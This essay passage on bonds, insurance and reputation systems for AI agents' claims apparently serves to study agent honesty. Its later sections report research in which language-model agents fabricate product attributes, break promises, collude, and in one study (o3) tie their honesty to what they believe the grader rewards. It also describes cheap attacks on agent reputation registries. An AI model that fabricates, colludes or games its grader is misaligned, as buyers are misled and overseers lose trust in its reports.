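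Rosanes identifies AIUC as the source of the report that GovAI published, so the main evidence that more of this insurance is needed comes from a company that sells it. But the actuary James Li Li sees a problem too. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li considers the pricing of insurance for agents unsettled because agents have limited records and can behave differently from run to run. GovAI expects that policies covering billions of dollars could exist by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates on matters such as incident data and standards.

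### Whether an insured agent becomes careless

People with insurance may take less care because someone else will pay, a problem economists call moral hazard. Hu and Chen list it among the open problems for their design, along with the risk that the least reliable agents will be the most eager to buy insurance. Research on these designs has not yet shown how insurance changes the accuracy of what agents say.

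The certificate example suggests that insurance cannot replace a bond as a deterrent to lying. If the insurer pays the whole loss, the operator faces no immediate loss from lying. A deductible would have to exceed $80 to make the lie unprofitable, which is as much as the bond the insurer was supposed to post. The operator therefore still has to put up the first $80, and insurance is useful for covering the much larger sum needed to compensate the manufacturer.

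Insurance may do better against carelessness. At the lapse and detection rates used earlier, each register search the research agent skips costs the insurer an average of $250 (2% × 25% × $50,000). The insurer could therefore require a saved copy of the register page with every claim and enforce this through its access to the logs. An uninsured operator with only an $80 bond would save money by skipping the search, so an insured agent could be more careful than an uninsured one. An insurer that competed for customers by asking few questions would lose this advantage.

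Insurance can also make the manufacturer less careful. If it knows that a policy will repay the full $50,000, its purchasing agent has little reason to search the register. If the policy repaid only 80%, the manufacturer would lose an average of $200 on each unchecked certificate (2% of $10,000), which is still ample reason to spend $1 on a search.

After a false claim, the insurer can also raise the operator's premium or refuse to renew its policy. In Hu and Chen's model, the loss of future business can deter misconduct even when the deductible is small. But this works only if insurers recognise the operator when it applies again, possibly with a new agent under a new name.

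## The case for reputation, and the problem of disposable identities

An insurer that considers an operator's past insurance claims is already using the operator's reputation. The fifth position would let everyone do the same. Each time somebody checked one of the research agent's statements, the result would go into a public record, and the purchasing agent would read that record before relying on the next statement.

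### What a record offers

A reputation record needs no deposit, so a small operator doesn't have to tie up the $240,000 that bonds on 100 claims a day would require. The operator risks future income instead. If the research agent earns $3 per claim, losing its customers for a month costs $9,000, far more than any single $80 bond.

Reputation can also use observations that prove little on their own, such as one late delivery after a confident forecast. If the research agent gave each of 100 deliveries a 90% chance of arriving on time and only 60 did, it is clearly overconfident. This is an advantage because forecasts and judgements are the hardest claims to check or to back with a bond.

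An agent can also have a separate record for each topic. If a research agent is excellent on certificates but poor on delivery times, a buyer can believe it only about certificates.

Finally, a bad record is useful even if it never changes what the agent writes. An agent can lose readers over a poor rating even if it has no memory of that rating.

### Turning checks into a score

Many reputation systems build on a formula from Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*. In its simplest form, the score is

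α / (α + β)

α and β both start at 1. Each true claim adds 1 to α and each false claim adds 1 to β, so a new agent scores 1/2, or 0.50. After 18 true claims and 2 false ones, the research agent scores 19/22, or 0.86. One more false claim lowers its score to 19/23, or 0.83. The same false claim would lower a new agent's score from 0.50 to 0.33, because the new agent has no record to offset it.

The score alone hides how much evidence there is. An agent with 100 true claims and 100 false ones scores 0.50, and so does an agent that nobody has ever checked. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, describe a public service called Cairn that deals with this. Agents use it to rate tools, data sources and one another. With n ratings, Cairn calculates a confidence of n/(n + 3) and publishes

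confidence × score + (1 − confidence) × 0.5

One terrible rating for a new agent gives a confidence of 1/4 and a published score of 0.46, so a single malicious rater can do little damage.

Old evidence should also count for less, but designers disagree about how. Johnson shrinks α and β by the same proportion while an agent is inactive, so the score stays the same but new evidence changes it more. After 100 idle rounds at Johnson's rate, the research agent still scores 0.86, but its next false claim lowers its score to 0.77 instead of 0.83. In Cairn, the score drifts back towards 0.5, and a rating loses half its weight every three days.

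A three-day half-life is too short for reports about the certificate, though it may suit a web service that breaks one day and works the next. A month after a buyer reports the lapse, the report has lost 99.9% of its weight, so a dishonest agent could just wait. Something similar happened in Chard and colleagues' simulations, where agents that turned bad after a good start lost most of their work, regained it as the evidence faded, and had to be caught again.

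### Weighting raters by their own standing

A dishonest operator can also create fifty agents that praise each other. One defence comes from file-sharing networks, where anonymous users spread fake files. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, give each participant a single trust value based on its history. In the version Johnson uses, a rating counts for more if the rater is trusted.

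Each agent divides its trust among the agents it has had good experiences with, and the system then recalculates everyone's trust until the numbers settle:

an agent's trust = (1 − ε) × (sum over its raters of the rater's trust × the share given to this agent) + ε × (its starting trust)

The administrators choose a few agents to receive starting trust, and ε sets how much that choice matters.

Suppose only the auditing agent has starting trust, and ε is 0.2. The auditing agent gives 75% of its trust to the research agent and 25% to a rival, and both give all of theirs to the auditing agent. The trust values settle at 0.56 for the auditing agent, 0.33 for the research agent and 0.11 for the rival. Fifty agents that praise only each other end up with 0, because none of the trust that enters the system reaches them.

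An honest newcomer that no trusted agent has used yet also gets a score of 0. The administrators have to choose the first trusted agents, which gives them a lot of power. The method also assumes that a reliable source is a reliable judge of others, but an agent that is careful about certificates could still rate other agents carelessly.

### Reputation in a simulated knowledge base

Johnson combines the two scores in a procedure for deciding which entries a shared knowledge base should accept. If an agent objects to a proposed entry, reviewers may discuss it and then vote, each giving a reason from a fixed list. Nobody sees the votes until voting closes. A vote's weight depends on the voter's Beta score and EigenTrust value, within upper and lower limits.

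Johnson tested the main parts on 100 simulated agents, which followed fixed rules and did not use language models. Under moderate adversity, 40% were honest and 10% malicious. The rest included lazy agents that approved everything, faulty ones, and some that copied the most reputable voter. In the stress test, 25% were honest and 20% malicious. The table shows precision, the share of accepted entries that were good.

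| Method | Moderate adversity | Stress test |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0.509 | 0.430 |
| Simple majority vote | 0.791 | 0.740 |
| Full procedure | 0.826 | 0.807 |
| Full procedure without reputation | 0.794 | 0.738 |
| Full procedure without hidden votes | 0.744 | 0.721 |

Hiding the votes helped most. Reputation helped less, but its effect was about twice as large in the stress test, where there were more bad votes to discount. Discussion had no measurable effect on precision. The procedure also includes sanctions, from warnings up to bans, but the simulation did not test them because no agent broke enough rules to trigger them.

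Johnson made a tenth of the agents copy others, and the benefit of hidden votes depends partly on that choice. Real agents may copy more or less often. Even with the full procedure, nearly one in five accepted entries fell below the quality threshold.

Johnson also replayed 1,670 decisions from Community Notes, the programme in which users of X rate notes added to posts. When a note had 5 to 15 ratings, the procedure matched the programme's decision 99.5% of the time, against 98.0% for a majority vote. When a note had more than 200, the majority vote did better, by 98.2% to 95.0%. Reputation is therefore most useful when few others have checked a claim, as is likely with a claim about one supplier's certificate.

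### Being right and outvoted

In Johnson's system, a reviewer's α rises when its vote matches the final decision, and its β rises when it doesn't. Suppose five reviewers, each with a score of 19/22, vote on the entry about supplier S. Four have read the supplier's brochure and vote to accept the entry. The auditing agent has searched the register and votes against it. The entry passes, so the scores of the four reviewers who were wrong rise to 0.87, and the auditing agent's score falls to 0.83. If this keeps happening, the one agent that checks will lose influence, and agents will be rewarded for predicting how the others will vote.

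Johnson partly corrects for this. An agent can dispute an accepted entry, and if the entry is withdrawn, the disputer gains reputation and those who approved the entry lose it. But only agents that already have a high score can file disputes, and they lose reputation if the dispute fails. An agent that has dissented correctly several times may no longer be allowed to file a dispute.

It would be better to change scores only when someone has compared the claim with the register or other outside evidence. That means paying for checks, but checking a random sample of claims would be enough. Without these checks, a score based on agreement measures how often an agent agrees with the majority.

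Reputation also works only if most agents are honest. In Chard and colleagues' simulations, agents that gave every other agent the lowest rating caused almost no false accusations until they approached half of the population, when nearly every honest agent looked dishonest. The change was sudden, so a system that has worked well for months may fail with little warning.

Another problem in the simulations came from using the scores too strictly. The scores identified persistent liars almost perfectly when agents chose partners at random, but detection nearly vanished when agents worked only with partners above a minimum score and confidence. Suspects then got no more work, so they received no more ratings. Such a rule also makes it hard for an honest newcomer to earn its first ratings. The manufacturer should therefore keep sending a few small, checkable jobs to agents it doesn't yet trust.

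Popularity is an even worse guide than agreement. Chard and colleagues had a language model judge the quality of three comments from each of 5,000 very active agents on Moltbook. Quality had almost no correlation with the site's karma score. The median karma was 117 for the agents judged worst and 116 for those judged best. Quality is broader than truth, but karma would still have been almost useless as a sign of reliability.

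### Records built on easy claims

An agent can also earn a good score by choosing what to talk about. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that agents could inflate their reputations by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

An agent can score well on certificates without any skill. If 98% of certificates are valid, an agent that writes "valid" every time without looking will be right about 98 times in 100 and score 0.97. An agent that forecasts late deliveries and gets 80 out of 100 right will score 0.79, so a buyer that picks the higher score will get the agent that never checks, even though the forecasts may be far more useful.

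Tomašev and colleagues suggest replacing the single score with a portfolio of signed credentials, each covering one skill and issued by another agent or a respected body. The purchasing agent could then ask for a source with a good record on safety certificates. This stops the research agent from using its record on certificates to sell delivery forecasts, but it doesn't expose the agent that always writes "valid". To do that, the record would have to give credit only for answers that improve on the obvious guess, as with payments for stated probabilities.

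Dividing a record by topic also leaves less evidence in each part. If 200 checked claims are spread evenly over 20 topics, each topic has only 10, and one false claim out of 10 could easily be bad luck.

### When a good name is worth betraying

Gatta and colleagues show that a better reputation can give an agent more to gain from cheating, so it may not always be a reason to trust the agent more. A good reputation attracts business, which raises the income from staying honest but also increases the amount the agent can take in a single betrayal before starting again under a new name.

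The main example is an agent that handles other people's money, but the same reasoning applies to information. A supplier with a lapsed certificate will pay more to have an agent falsely report it as valid if that agent has 200 readers than if it has two.

In each period, the agent compares two totals. If it stays honest, it gets

f × v − a × b × v − q + d × (future value of the name it has kept)

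If it betrays its customers, it gets

(s − b) × v − k + d × (future value after the betrayal)

Here *v* is the business that the agent's reputation brings in. The agent earns a share *f* of this as fees, and could steal a share *s*. It must post a share *b* as a bond, which it loses if it cheats, and each dollar of the bond costs it *a* in lost earnings. Doing good work costs *q*, and starting again costs *k*. *d*, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values a dollar next period compared with a dollar now. The agent cheats its customers if the second total is larger.

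The calculation is simplest when reputations change very slowly. An honest agent then keeps the same amount of business indefinitely, and a new identity continues to get little. The honest agent's fees are worth (f − a × b) × v / (1 − d) in total. The table uses values from Gatta and colleagues' numerical examples: a fee of 6%, a possible theft of 70%, a bond cost of 3%, and d = 0.9. If the most successful agent handles $1,000 per period, restarting costs $50 and a new identity handles $10 per period.

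| Business per period | Bond | Value of staying honest | Value of betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | None | $240 | $235 |
| $1,000 | None | $600 | $655 |
| $400 | 20% | $216 | $155 |
| $1,000 | 20% | $540 | $455 |

Without a bond, the small agent stays honest but the successful one cheats, because each extra dollar of business adds 60 cents to the value of staying honest and 70 cents to the value of cheating.

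The opposite holds for a patient operator. At d = 0.95, each extra dollar adds $1.20 to the value of honesty, so a better reputation makes betrayal less attractive. An operator that expects to be in business for years will protect its name, which it would have little reason to do if it planned to close next month.

### What a bond adds to reputation

In the table, a 20% bond keeps both agents honest. The successful agent loses $200 if it cheats. But the bond also makes honesty worth $60 less to the successful agent and $24 less to the small one, because the money could have been earning interest elsewhere.

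A bond can even increase the temptation to cheat if holding it is expensive enough. This happens for agents with a lot of business when a is greater than 1 − d, because each dollar of bond then costs an honest agent more over time than it takes from a cheat. Gatta and colleagues prove that, in the simple version of the model, a larger bond still never turns an honest agent into a cheat. They assume that an honest agent's fees always exceed the cost of its bond, and leave bonds too large to meet that condition for later work.

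In the model, a larger bond also leads an honest agent to put less effort into its work, because additional business is worth less to it. For the research agent, less effort could mean fewer searches of the register. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest bond that prevents cheating. They also suggest paying interest on bonds, which would reduce the harm to honest agents.

Another result of the model is that cheating is usually more attractive when an agent can keep its old name than when it has to start again under a new one. This is because one lie barely changes a long record. After 980 true claims and 20 false ones, an agent has a Beta score of 0.979, and one more false claim lowers it to 0.978. The drop is just as small if that claim was a deliberate lie that earned the agent thousands of dollars. A reputation system should therefore treat a proven lie differently from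 an ordinary mistake, for instance by erasing the agent's record.

Wiping out an agent's record is a serious punishment only if new identities start with much less business. An agent loses less by abandoning a good reputation when it can easily rebuild one. Gatta and colleagues build on work by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick on "cheap pseudonyms", names that people can easily drop and replace.

### The ERC-8004 registries

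ERC-8004, a standard for recording AI agents on blockchains, went live on Ethereum in January 2026. One registry gives each agent an identity, a second collects reviews of agents, and a third is meant to hold independent checks of their work. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and review on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered identities but no working version of the registry for independent checks.

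| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered identities | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| With a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving an agent's score past 90 | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

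Most of the identities were placeholders. On Ethereum, more than half didn't link to a description of the agent. The paper's percentages count agents whose files listed a service, whether or not it responded, although the abstract refers to "live" services.

The reviews are in worse shape. Reviewers can put any number in the score field, so ratings out of 5, ratings out of 100 and monthly revenue in dollars can all end up in the same average. A single review can also outweigh all the others. To move an average from m to t when there are n reviews, an attacker submits one review with the value

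(n + 1) × t − n × m

The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9. One review of about −155,000 would bring its average to 0. Limiting scores to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but the typical agent had so few reviews that one extra score of 100 would still raise its average above 90.

Between 98.7% and 100% of the reviews had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task to show that the reviewer had used the agent. The registry forbids owners from reviewing their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening a second wallet.

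Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers as coordinated when their wallets had first received money from the same source. This evidence is indirect, because unrelated people may get their first funds from the same exchange. But the largest groups also reviewed many agents in turn with the same scores and labels, which looks much more like software than independent customers. Among agents that also had unflagged reviews, the flagged reviews typically raised scores by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered them by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

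On Base, the typical agent had received about 70 cents in payments that the researchers could trace to it. This was still 259 times the cost of changing its score, but with so little money at stake, few people in this young market had much reason to protect a good name. The study also didn't measure how often agents cheated their customers.

The study does show that a reputation can be nearly free to rebuild, which matters a great deal in Gatta and colleagues' model. If an agent can immediately buy its old standing for a new identity, cheating doesn't reduce its future earnings, and only the current period counts. The agent with $1,000 of business then compares $60 in fees with $700 from cheating, less a few cents for a new name and some reviews. A 20% bond no longer keeps it honest. The bond would have to be about 66% of its business, because the risk of losing its reputation no longer deters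 it.

### Repairing the registries

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes to the standard:

- Use one common test to tell working agents from reserved names, and hide the reserved names from searches.
- Give each kind of score a fixed unit and range, so that people average only comparable numbers.
- Replace the average with a median or trimmed average, and limit how much each reviewer can contribute.
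- Require reviewers to link to a payment or task, or at least show which reviews have such evidence.
- Make influence more expensive as more money depends on the score, for example through a bond that a reviewer can lose in a dispute.
- Group reviewers by who funds them, and limit the influence of each group.

They have not built or tested this combination, and some of the changes would achieve little alone. A median limits the effect of extreme scores, but an attacker can still shift it by adding reviews from new identities. The average rated agent on Base had about four reviews, so five fake ones, costing just over a cent in total, would decide its median. Proof of payment is also easy to fake, since an operator can pay its own agent from a second wallet and get the money back.

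Limiting the combined influence of wallets with the same funder looks like the most important change, because it makes additional wallets less useful. Operators could respond by funding their wallets through separate exchanges. Enforcing the limit would then require stronger proof that two reviewers are different people or companies.

### Making an identity costly to replace

One way to make identities less disposable is to pay new agents less until they have a track record. Suppose each agent earns $3 less per claim for its first 27 claims. Replacing an identity then costs $81, about as much as losing the $80 bond that was enough to deter a $20 lie. An honest agent pays the $81 only once, whereas the bond cost it about $2.09 per claim, so reputation is cheaper after 39 claims.

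Buyers benefit from the discount, so it isn't wasted. But every honest newcomer has to offer it, and it has to grow with the possible gain from lying. If the research agent could earn $200 from ten buyers with one lie, the discount would have to last for 267 claims, which many small operators could not afford. Johnson's system has a similar trial period, when new agents have little influence and cannot review others. Johnson admits that this is weak protection against someone patient enough to start thousands of agents and wait.

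Another way is to attach the record to the operator. If the data company's name appears on the record of every agent it runs, the company gains nothing by closing one agent and opening another. This needs only the thin kind of identity that links an agent to a person or company, so readers don't have to settle whether two copies of a program are the same agent. A careful company could also launch a new agent without having to build a reputation from zero. However, this method reduces privacy, and a dishonest operator might still set up a new company, although that takes more time and money than opening a wallet.

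The identity must also be hard to sell. In ERC-8004, each identity is a token that its owner can transfer. An honest operator leaving the business could sell a well-reviewed agent to a buyer who wants to use its reputation to profit from a single lie. Tying the reviews to the operator would prevent this if they stayed with the seller after the sale.

Even under a permanent name, an agent's record may be a poor guide to its next claim if the operator has replaced the model behind it. The old record is still evidence of how carefully the operator chooses and tests its models, so rather than discard it, a registry could apply Johnson's form of decay at each change of model. If it cut the counts of true and false claims to a tenth, an agent with 980 true claims and 20 false ones would keep its score of 0.98. Ten false claims in a row would then lower the score to 0.89, instead of 0.97 with the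 full record, and readers would notice the change much sooner.

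## Do penalties change what language models say?

Bonds and reputations work only if penalties change the behavior of whoever makes false claims. If the data company loses $80 whenever its research agent wrongly clears a supplier, it can add a register search or switch to a better model. But a language model writes the words "supplier S holds a valid safety certificate", and it has no money and may not remember the last penalty.

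A penalty could reach the model's next claim by three routes.

- **Reading.** The model's input mentions the penalty, for example as a rule in its instructions or a note that its last claim cost $80. The effect may end when that text leaves the input.
- **Training.** A developer uses penalties to adjust the model itself, so that it makes fewer false claims even when nothing in its input mentions a penalty.
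- **The operator.** The company that pays changes the agent's instructions, tools or model. The model need not know that a penalty exists.

Most experiments so far test how a model responds to reading about a penalty, because that takes only a change of prompt. Few of them measure false claims. The others measure bets, broken promises or collusion, so they are weaker evidence about what an agent would write in a shared memory.

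### Merchants that lose sales for lying

The experiment closest to the certificate example is in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used real product catalogues to build a simulated marketplace, where language models acted as merchants and wrote their own listings. Each merchant saw only some of its product's true attributes. The researchers counted a fabrication when a merchant added an attribute that the product did not have, such as "waterproof".

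Telling the merchants to be honest did little to reduce fabrication, which still ranged from 63% to 80% when they were under pressure to beat competitors. This was partly because one version of the prompt made beating competitors their only objective and another told them to ignore generic disclaimers. Yang and colleagues also tried six wordings of the honesty instruction. Only a warning about complaints, lost reputation and penalties made a large difference, and only on two of the four models. With that warning, the fabrication rate was 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 81% for Gemma and 72% for Llama.

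They then added a real cost. The platform in the simulation cannot see which attributes are true. It sees only complaints, some from misled buyers and some from satisfied buyers who complain by mistake. A rule called CARP (Complaint-driven Adaptive Reputation Penalty) lowers a merchant's reputation each round by

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

- D is the complaint rate that round.
- τ is the rate that the platform tolerates. About 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake in the simulation, and τ is 7.5%.
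- The "max" means that a merchant below the tolerated rate pays nothing.
- r is the merchant's current reputation, from 0 to 1, which buyers see as zero to five stars.
- λ sets how much harsher the penalty is for merchants with good reputations. At the value used, 3.6, the multiplier rises from 1 at zero stars to 4.6 at five.
- c sets the overall strength.

Suppose c is 0.5 and a fifth of buyers complain, 12.5 percentage points above the tolerated rate. A five-star merchant then loses 0.5 × 4.6 × 0.125 = 0.29 of its reputation, or about 1.4 stars. A merchant with two and a half stars loses about 0.9 stars. Both regain a little each round.

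The rule is harsher on trusted merchants because buyers scrutinise them less, so each complaint probably represents more misled buyers. Yang and colleagues assumed how many more rather than measuring it. The tolerance protects honest merchants, who kept all their sales under CARP but only 89% without the tolerance. Buyers in the simulation also buy less from merchants with poor ratings, so the rule can protect buyers even from a merchant that never changes what it writes.

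### What made the merchants stop

CARP works alongside a second mechanism, SPARC (Self-Penalty-Aware Reflective Correction). When a merchant's reputation falls in a round, SPARC adds a short note to the merchant's input. The note attributes the fall to whatever the merchant last changed in its listing and ends, "Reverse that specific change this round." A version with memory keeps repeating the lesson after the reputation recovers.

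To measure the penalty's effect, Yang and colleagues compared these merchants with others who could lie without penalty because their reputation stayed high whatever they wrote. They also gave some merchants a neutral note of the same length at the same moments, which only asked them to review how they had organised and worded the listing.

| Condition | Effect on fabrication |
|---|---|
| Lying is free, no note | Starting point for comparison |
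| Lying is free, neutral note | Within 4 percentage points of the starting point |
| Penalty, neutral note | Almost the same as the neutral note without a penalty |
| Penalty, SPARC note with memory | 17 to 62 points lower than the neutral note without a penalty |

The penalty alone had almost no effect on the merchants, which kept fabricating after seeing their ratings and sales fall. With the SPARC note, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 points on the two open models, Gemma and Llama, which fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 points on the other two. Without memory, the merchants fabricated less while their reputation was falling but went back to it once their reputation recovered.

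Stating the rule was not enough either. Some merchants read in every round that unsupported claims lead to complaints, a lower reputation and fewer buyers. Under the penalty, they often gave these consequences as a reason to remove a claim, but their fabrication rate stayed near 50%, compared with 6% to 31% for merchants that received the SPARC note.

Yang and colleagues' experiment can't establish their conclusion that the merchants became honest out of self-interest, because the SPARC note is also an instruction. Merchants trying to outdo rivals mostly add claims, so undoing the last change will often remove a false one. No merchant received the same note without a penalty. If merchants with steady sales would also have obeyed it, the penalty only determined when the note appeared. The result is still useful to an operator, since a fall in reputation is a good time to make an agent reconsider,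 but it is weak evidence that models try to avoid losses.

Another test suggests that these models are bad at weighing a penalty against a gain. The researchers told merchants that the platform tolerated a few complaints and asked them to fabricate as much as they could without exceeding the limit. The merchants exceeded it, fabricating at rates of 47% to 77%, and their reputations collapsed. A merchant that misjudges a penalty this badly will not stop lying at the calculated point where lying becomes unprofitable. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may calculate better.

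### Betting with pretend money

*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) tested whether models predict more accurately when they place bets. Three models had to predict whether six others would answer maths and logic questions correctly. In the control condition, they said only yes or no. In the betting condition, they started with a million units of an invented currency and staked between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction, winning or losing the amount staked. In both conditions, the models learned the results after every 25 questions.

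The bettors were right 81.5% of the time and the control group 79.1%. With only nine runs in each condition, a gap this large could easily be chance (p = .089). Between the first round and the last, the bettors improved by 12 points and the control group by 3, but the bettors also started 4 points behind. By the last round they led 87% to 82%.

Four of the six models answered at least 90% of the questions correctly, and the other two answered 22% and 38% correctly. Always predicting success for the four and failure for the two would have been right 86% of the time, which is higher than both groups' overall scores. The predictors saw descriptions of the models without their names, so a large part of their task was learning which models were weak.

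Bet size was more informative. Predictions with stakes of up to 1,000 were right 74% of the time, while those with stakes of 40,000 or more were right 99% of the time (168 out of 170). A purchasing agent that could see such stakes would know which claims to check first. But Todasco never asked the control group how confident it was. The control group might have ranked its predictions just as well by giving a percentage for each, with nothing at stake. The experiment therefore shows that models can express useful degrees of confidence through bets, but it doesn't show that the prospect of losing money improves their judgement.

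The models also did not use the betting strategy that would have won the most on average, which was to stake the maximum on their ten or so surest predictions in the first round and almost nothing on the rest. Most bets were moderate, which suggests that the models were either being cautious or treating the stake as a confidence rating. The models had no reason to lie, and there was little chance to see how they react to serious losses because no predictor finished any round with less money than it started with.

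### Senders with a reason to exaggerate

The cheap-talk benchmark gives models a reason to mislead. Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight models play the research agent, whose operator wants the purchasing agent to order more than supplier S's quality justifies. If both agents act in their own interest, the research agent can credibly report only broad categories. The models revealed 1.8 to 4.5 times as much information as the most informative outcome possible between self-interested agents. They revealed about as much when the prompt told them to maximise their own payoff as when it stressed honesty.

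The models' messages revealed a lot but were usually not honest, because they gave the true figure plus the bias. If S's quality was 0.20 and the operator wanted an order 0.12 higher, a typical message was "0.32". A reader that believed this message would order 0.32, as the operator wanted. The models still scored high because a reader that knows about the bias can subtract 0.12 and recover the true figure.

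The benchmark could not show whether the models would resist deceiving a reader when they could gain from it. Its simulated reader had learned from the full set of messages how to correct for exaggeration, so vagueness could only hurt the sender. The models may have revealed so much because they are inclined to, or because no other strategy would have served them better. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge this and propose next testing a setting where vagueness benefits the sender.

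### Broken promises and misdirected punishment

Models showed much less restraint when they could gain by breaking their word. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six simple games. Each model read that it had publicly promised a certain action, read the other players' promises, and then chose privately. The models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios. They did so 73% of the time when it would benefit them without harming the group, and 38% of the time when they would gain at the group's expense. Most of their written explanations showed little or no awareness that they were breaking a promise.

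In one game, for example, everyone loses $5 if nobody volunteers for a task. If somebody does, volunteers get nothing and everyone else gets $1. A model that has promised to volunteer gains $1 by backing out if another player has also promised. But the researchers had made the promise on the model's behalf and told it to maximise its payout, so it may have treated the promise as background information. Breaking the promise carried no penalty, so the study doesn't show how models would respond to a fine.

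Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, also found that agents competing for resources misstated their planned attacks even when nobody had told them they could lie. Agents used up the shared resources more slowly when they could see whether their neighbours had kept to earlier declarations. This is evidence that such a record helps a group, but it doesn't show that having a bad record makes a liar more truthful.

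In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), being able to punish each other made agents slightly less cooperative. Each of four agents receives 20 tokens a round and decides how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 to each agent, so the group gets 1.6 but the contributor gets back only 0.4. In one version, agents can then spend a token to take three from another agent. Among people, this option raises final-round contributions by about 12 tokens. Across six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model, it lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

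At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more were punished more. Losing tokens after being generous gives an agent a reason to contribute less, so the fall in contributions doesn't necessarily mean that models ignore penalties. The largest model did punish low contributors, but its contributions still fell by half a token. The models were small and old, and the experiment measured contributions rather than claims. Still, the result suggests that agents that penalise each other for what they write could punish honest agents and so discourage honesty.

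### A deposit that worked

A penalty in the rules from the start had a large effect in *Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The simulated agents earned 100 units per completed task and could collude to keep the best tasks for themselves or to block others. Each agent posted a deposit, which it lost if the system confirmed that it had colluded. An agent that reported its partners in time received their deposits.

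Without a deposit, the agents always colluded. In runs with the models' random variation switched off, collusion stopped at a deposit of 1,000 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2,000 with DeepSeek V3.2. A larger deposit also increases the reward for informing, so agents may have stopped colluding to avoid losing money or because they or their partners could gain by informing.

Liu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the penalty from that of the reward by removing the reward. At a deposit of 500, GPT-5.4 colluded 67% of the time without the reward, compared with 53% with it. The rate was still below 100%, so the threat of losing the deposit seems to have had some effect by itself. But DeepSeek's collusion without the reward rose again at deposits above 3,000 and reached 53% at 4,000. Under standard deterrence theory, a bigger penalty should never encourage an offence, so the theory may be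 an unreliable guide to how a model responds.

### Collusion that outlasts its reward

Liu and colleagues' deposit was in place before any agents colluded. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) asks whether changing incentives can end misconduct that has already become routine. Two agents check pieces of code and then judge each other's work. The rules let an agent accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log, but each log is at least 2,000 characters long and a message can hold only 200. An agent that follows the rules must therefore reject everything. A correct judgement earns 10 points, so accepting is usually profitable.

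After a while, both agents start accepting each other's work based on a summary, which Cahyono counts as collusion. This resembles the summarising agent vouching for a certificate it has not checked. For each of three models, Cahyono saved 15 histories at the point where the agents were colluding, then continued each history under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents accepted each other's work.

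| What happened next | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continued | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward ended, and a notice told the agents | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward continued, with an unexplained 10-point penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with an audit message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward ended, and both agents lost their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

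The unexplained penalty had no statistically significant effect on any model. The audit message reduced collusion in all 15 of GPT-6-Luna's histories and had a smaller effect on DeepSeek. Gemini's collusion also dropped, but that could be chance.

The penalty was too small for a strong test of deterrence. An agent lost 10 points for accepting its partner's work without the full log and earned 10 for a correct judgement. If a wrong judgement earns nothing, an agent that is sure the work is good scores zero whether it accepts without the full log or rejects.

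The result for the cancelled reward is harder to dismiss, because the agents had nothing left to gain and pairs that had never received a reward never colluded. One Gemini agent noted that following the rules had led to failure and that a pragmatic approach had been rewarded. It described itself as torn now that the rewards had ended, but accepted the summary anyway. Accepting a summary is not an outrageous response to a rule that nobody can follow, so a plainly false claim might be easier to stop. But the experiment suggests that an operator should not expect an agent to drop a habit just because it is no longer rewarded, at least while the agent still remembers the habit.

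### What training on penalties might teach

A developer could also apply the penalty during training. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader deducts points for false claims about certificates, the model should learn to make fewer of them. But it may instead learn to make claims that score well even when they are false.

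*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in OpenAI's o3 model. The researchers took an early and a late version from a training run that included no safety training, and trained copies of each on thousands of invented documents. Some copies read that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and others read the reverse. The copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

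The early version broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. Further training had made the model's honesty depend much more on what it had learned the grader rewarded.

This partly supports the use of penalties. A model that expected its grader to punish falsehood might be very truthful, and the late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it expected honesty to score well. But the model would be reliable only where it expected the grader to notice a falsehood. If the grader checks every certificate against the register, the model has to tell the truth about certificates to score well. If the grader only checks that a claim has a link attached, the model may learn to attach a link to whatever it writes. For a claim like "supplier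 S is reliable", where even a careful grader has little evidence to check, the model may learn to sound convincing.

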